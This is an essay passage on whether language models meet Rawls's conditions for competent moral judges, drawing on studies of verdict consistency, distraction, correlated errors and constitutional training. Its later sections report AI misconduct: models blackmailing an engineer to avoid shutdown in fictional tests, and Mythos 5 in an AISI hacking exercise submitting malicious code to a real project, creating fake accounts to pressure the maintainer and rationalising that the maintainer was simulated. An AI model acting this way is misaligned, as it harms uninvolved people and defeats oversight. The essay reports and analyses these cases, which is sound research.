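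Emphatic wording is a poor substitute. In excerpts that Järviniemi and colleagues published from the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 concludes in capital letters that it is connected to the real GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In another excerpt it concludes, also in capitals, that GitHub is a simulation. The team picked these passages for clarity, so they may not be typical. They also concern a question of fact, whereas on moral questions nobody can count how often the confident answers were right.

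Regularity is easier to measure. In the experiment by Libert and colleagues, six of the nine models, acting as the financial company's assistant, made opposite choices in response to the same prompt roughly half the time. Someone who asked one of these models only once might get a confident answer without learning that another run could produce the opposite one.

Regularity also depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. Libert and colleagues ran seven models 300 times at each of several temperatures on a story in which the model can trade shares on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at the lowest temperature and in 53.3% at a higher one. Three other models hardly ever broke them at any temperature. A hospital that tested DeepSeek only at the lowest temperature would think its verdicts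 much more regular than they are at the higher one.

An investigator does not need to know the right answers to moral questions to test whether a model's stated confidence in its verdicts is informative. Suppose a model labels 100 verdicts certain and 100 doubtful, and the investigator then rewords every case without changing the facts. If rewording reverses 5 of the certain verdicts and 40 of the doubtful ones, stated confidence helps predict which verdicts will last. If it reverses 20 of each, the investigator should ignore stated confidence. The test would not show that the lasting verdicts are correct, but Rawls did not treat certitude as a sign of correctness either.

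### Stability and irrelevant details

Stability requires judges to agree with one another, and judges whose own verdicts change for no reason will rarely do so. Shaw and colleagues tested whether irrelevant emotional passages change models' verdicts, just as pleasant smells and loud noises seem to affect people's behaviour. They collected 30 short passages and 30 pictures, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant. The passages described things such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. For dilemmas from MoralChoice, the team put the passage first and introduced the dilemma with "Later", to make clear that the two were unrelated.

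Unpleasant passages generally made models more likely to break ordinary moral rules and more likely to condemn other people. The largest effect was in Llama 3.2 3B. On dilemmas with an obviously better answer, an unpleasant passage lowered its probability of choosing that answer by more than 30 percentage points on average.

The 30-point drop compares an unpleasant passage with no passage at all, and pleasant and neutral passages also lowered the probability in Llama 3.2 3B. Compared with a neutral passage, an unpleasant one had an effect of little more than 10 points in any model. Most of the drop therefore came from adding text of any kind, which is still a fault in a judge but has little to do with emotion. Three of the four models, including Llama 3.2 3B, were also very small. The fourth, GPT-4.1, is much larger, and the passages made no statistically significant difference when it judged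 other people's conduct. In MoralChoice, the models also had to choose between two letters without writing out any reasoning, so their answers were hardly verdicts reached after careful inquiry.

The results show what an investigator should check, although they do not show that current models are this easily distracted. Checking is easier with a model than with a person. A human judge remembers the case from last week, but an investigator can put the same dispute to fifty fresh copies of a model, each with a different opening, and keep the verdict only if it is the same every time.

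The investigator still has to decide which details are irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a related test that adds vivid details, such as "terrified screams", to the account of the suffering that breaking a rule would relieve. A changed verdict may mean that melodrama swayed the model, but vivid details can also help judges appreciate what an interest means to the people who have it, as Rawls wanted them to. It is safer to vary a detail such as the smell of drains in the next street, which is less likely to bear on the case.

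Kasat and colleagues found that language models gave similar kinds of reasons across different moral dilemmas, which may seem to suggest that their judgments are stable. They gave 13 models six dilemmas and sorted more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. Reasoning at the low stages appeals to punishment or self-interest, at the middle stages to social expectations and law, and at the highest to abstract principles. About half of human adults reason mainly at the fourth stage. The models gave reasons at the fifth or sixth stage in 86% of answers, and every model's average fell between 5.0 and 6.0, regardless of the dilemma or the wording of the instructions.

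However, this consistency was in the type of reason, and Rawls's condition concerns verdicts. In one of the dilemmas, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. If one model appealed to human dignity to defend the theft and another appealed to it to condemn the theft, they would get the same score. Kasat and colleagues infer from the uniform scores that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance. They may be right, but a thoughtful person might also cite rights and fairness in all six dilemmas while deciding each on its facts.

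They also found that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers classed as lower-stage. The gap was widest in three mid-sized models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning. The measure is doubtful, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage may favour or oppose the theft. The mismatch would be clearer if a model's stated principle was that need should decide who gets the last parcel of food, but its choice was the person who needed it less. Even that would not disqualify the verdict under the 1951 procedure, since a considered judgment includes no reasons, though it would matter to the person who lost the parcel and asked why.

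### Why many copies count as few judges

A developer can run a million copies of a model at once, but the copies may all give the same verdict. The leanings of many judges cancel out only if those leanings differ.

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a group's agreement is worth. Suppose each of *n* judges scores a dispute from 0 to 10 according to how strongly one side should prevail, and each score is the right answer plus an error. Let the errors have variance *v* (a measure of how widely they spread) and let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The average of the *n* scores then has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* judges with unrelated errors would have an error variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number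 of judges:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about 2.

| Judges | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The effective number of judges never exceeds 1/*r*, however many there are. Lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore raises that number more than adding another 900 judges does. The formula concerns averages of scores and is only a rough guide to yes-or-no verdicts, but correlation makes a large difference there too. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, two independent judges who agree are right with odds of only 2.25 to 1, whereas a hundred who agreed would almost certainly be right.

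Copies of one model share all their learned settings, so their errors differ only through chance and the text in each copy's conversation. Running many copies helps establish a model's usual verdict by averaging away the chance variation, but it can't remove a leaning that every copy has. Rawls's requirement that judges come from different times and places was in effect a way of keeping *r* low, and a model consulted in both Glasgow and Texas is still only one judge.

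Models from different developers should be less alike, but they learn from overlapping text and go through similar training. Shaw and colleagues' results suggest that they share some errors, since unpleasant passages pushed all four models towards breaking rules. Libert and colleagues also found differences between models. As the financial assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 usually sent the link the company preferred. Neither study gives a value for *r*.

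Independence is hard to measure because the formula requires the correlation between judges' errors. Two models that both condemn abandoning the victim of a hit-and-run may agree because both are right, not because they share a fault. Counting how often models agree would therefore make them seem less independent than they are.

Even without an answer key, an investigator can detect one kind of error by checking whether a model's verdict changes after an irrelevant change in the case. Suppose two models judge the same 100 cases, and rewording reverses each model's verdict in 20 of them. If the reversals were unrelated, both models would reverse in about 4 of the same cases. If both reverse in 15, they share a weakness, and the investigator should not count them as two independent judges. This test would miss errors that no rewording exposes, such as a prejudice both models learned from the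 same books.

### Verdicts from a model trained on principles

Rawls's last condition excludes verdicts that a judge reaches by consciously applying ethical principles. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a document it calls a constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this training works.

They wanted to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut the model down. Their first attempt used about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

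A quite different set of examples, in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, matched the best results of the earlier approach with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The team divided the constitution into sections and had Claude write a dilemma for each, draft a reply, and then rewrite the reply to fit the section as closely as possible. The rewriting mattered most, since misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19% without it.

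The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The training improved behaviour in situations unlike its examples, whereas training directly on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. The models did not fully absorb the lessons, however, since a model's answers about what "Claude" believes still differed from its answers about what it believed itself.

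This is an impressive way of improving conduct, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the model's verdicts as evidence. Suppose the constitution includes a principle that people should respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment, and the trained model sides with a patient who refuses. The verdict fits the principle because somebody rewrote the training examples until they fitted it. The philosophy lecturer's verdict on the trumpet had the same defect.

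The purpose of Rawls's condition was to avoid circularity, and for that it makes little difference whether a principle shapes a verdict as it is given or earlier, during training. One could object that the lecturer applied her principle consciously, while a trained model may give a verdict without mentioning the constitution. The model would then meet the condition as worded, much as someone with a religious upbringing can judge a case without thinking of scripture, but the worry about circularity would remain. The same worry arises about the religious upbringing, though it is milder because parents do not rewrite a child's every answer to match a text.

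Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that a written document can determine a model's values. They trained models on texts discussing a specification of intended behaviour, then gave them examples of good behaviour to imitate. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier texts had discussed different specifications. If two companies each trained a model this way and cited its verdicts in support of their specification, both would find that the verdicts agreed closely with it.

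This also means that the better such training generalises, the less useful the model's verdicts are for testing the principles. If the training affected only cases like its examples, an investigator could use the model's verdicts on all other cases. The verdicts may still help to test a principle that the constitution doesn't mention and that implies nothing in it, such as the principle that a longer wait should break a tie between two equally hungry people.

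The method of Li and colleagues might also help to separate verdicts that depend on a specification from those that don't. An investigator could train one copy of a model on a specification that favours need, a second on one that favours work, and a third on neither. If all three gave the same verdict, neither specification could have produced it. The verdict might still come from principles in the text that all three learned from at the start, which includes a good deal of moral philosophy.

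### Alignment as reflective equilibrium

If a model's verdicts can't be used to test the principles that shaped them, perhaps testing is the wrong aim. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes that developers understand alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values, as a search for wide reflective equilibrium. A developer would keep adjusting its principles, its background theories and its judgments about what a model should do until they fit together. For example, a psychological theory about the effects of wording might lead the developer to distrust a judgment that people reach only when an outcome is described in terms of deaths rather than lives saved.

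The proposal would remove the circularity objection, because from 1971 Rawls counted judgments that a person had revised to fit a principle. Brophy argues that developers' cycles of training, criticism and correction already resemble the method. But he says constitutional training often lacks a crucial part of it, because the principles are used to correct the model's verdicts but are not revised in light of them. He compares such a constitution to the US Constitution, which judges may reinterpret without amending.

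Using judgments to revise the constitution, as well as the constitution to revise judgments, would require a source of judgments that can disagree with the constitution, and a model trained to agree with it is a poor source. Suppose a constitution always puts a patient's stated wishes first, and the model advises a ward to accept a frightened man's refusal of treatment even though he has misunderstood his diagnosis. The model may report no conflict between its verdict and its principles. Nurses who have seen such cases might report one, and the developer could then amend the principle and train a new model. But people outside the model, such as these nurses, would then have the role Rawls gave to competent judges, and the developer would still need a way to choose them.

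Brophy answers the credibility objection much as Daniels did. He also accepts that different groups may reach different equilibria, and suggests comparing these by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. These standards are reasonable for a developer that wants to improve its own principles. But a hospital that disagrees with the developer about how much age should matter would learn that the developer's principles, judgments and theories fit together, without yet having a reason to prefer them to its own.

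Brophy's proposal therefore helps most with the principles that developers write down. It gives developers a reason to publish the judgments that support each principle, and to say which judgments they overruled and why. The trained model's agreement with those principles still isn't independent support for them.

### Verdict and conduct

All seven conditions concern what a judge decides about other people's conflicts, not how the judge acts. An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows why this difference matters for AI systems, which increasingly carry out long tasks as well as answering questions.

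UK AISI set Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

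Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the incident with simulated responses in place of the internet. On long tasks, a model works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The team stopped the record just before the attack and added signs to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They let the model carry on from the edited summary and, separately, asked it whether an attack would be within the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

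The edits changed the model's answers much more than its conduct. After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and harmful. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, though its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Also, saying "this would harm a real person outside the exercise" is not quite the same as judging "this would be wrong", although it is hard to imagine a competent judge who accepted the first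 and denied the second.

Human judges can also judge well and act badly. The postman could settle the quarrel about the trumpet fairly and then play his own radio at midnight, and Rawls would still count his verdict, because the procedure only needs him to judge. A hospital that asks a model who should get the last intensive-care bed is likewise using it only as a judge. If the hospital lets the same model admit and discharge patients, it relies on the model's conduct, and a record of excellent verdicts is not enough to justify that.

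Verdicts and conduct are still related, though. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, teaching a model to give better advice also made it behave better when it could act for itself. They think the earlier misbehaviour arose largely because Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the gap they found may arise because the training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They couldn't test this explanation because they had too little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

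The model's reasons during the task suggest another explanation, related to Rawls's requirement that a judge have nothing to gain. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and many of its arguments were bad. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI system because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that would let the task continue. The further the model had got with the task, the more often it said, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence did not support this.

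Rawls meant his condition to exclude this kind of partiality. An unfinished task seems to affect a model's reasoning much as having a salary or family to protect affects a person's. On this interpretation, a verdict a model gives in the middle of a task fails the condition, even if the same model meets it when asked about the case separately.

The hospital could test for the effect before giving a model any power over admissions. In the morning, staff would describe the two patients who need the last intensive-care bed and ask the model only for its verdict. They would then give it a day's work on simulated patients, with an instruction to free ten beds by evening, and have the same dispute arise when it had freed nine. Staff would compare what the model did with its morning verdict.
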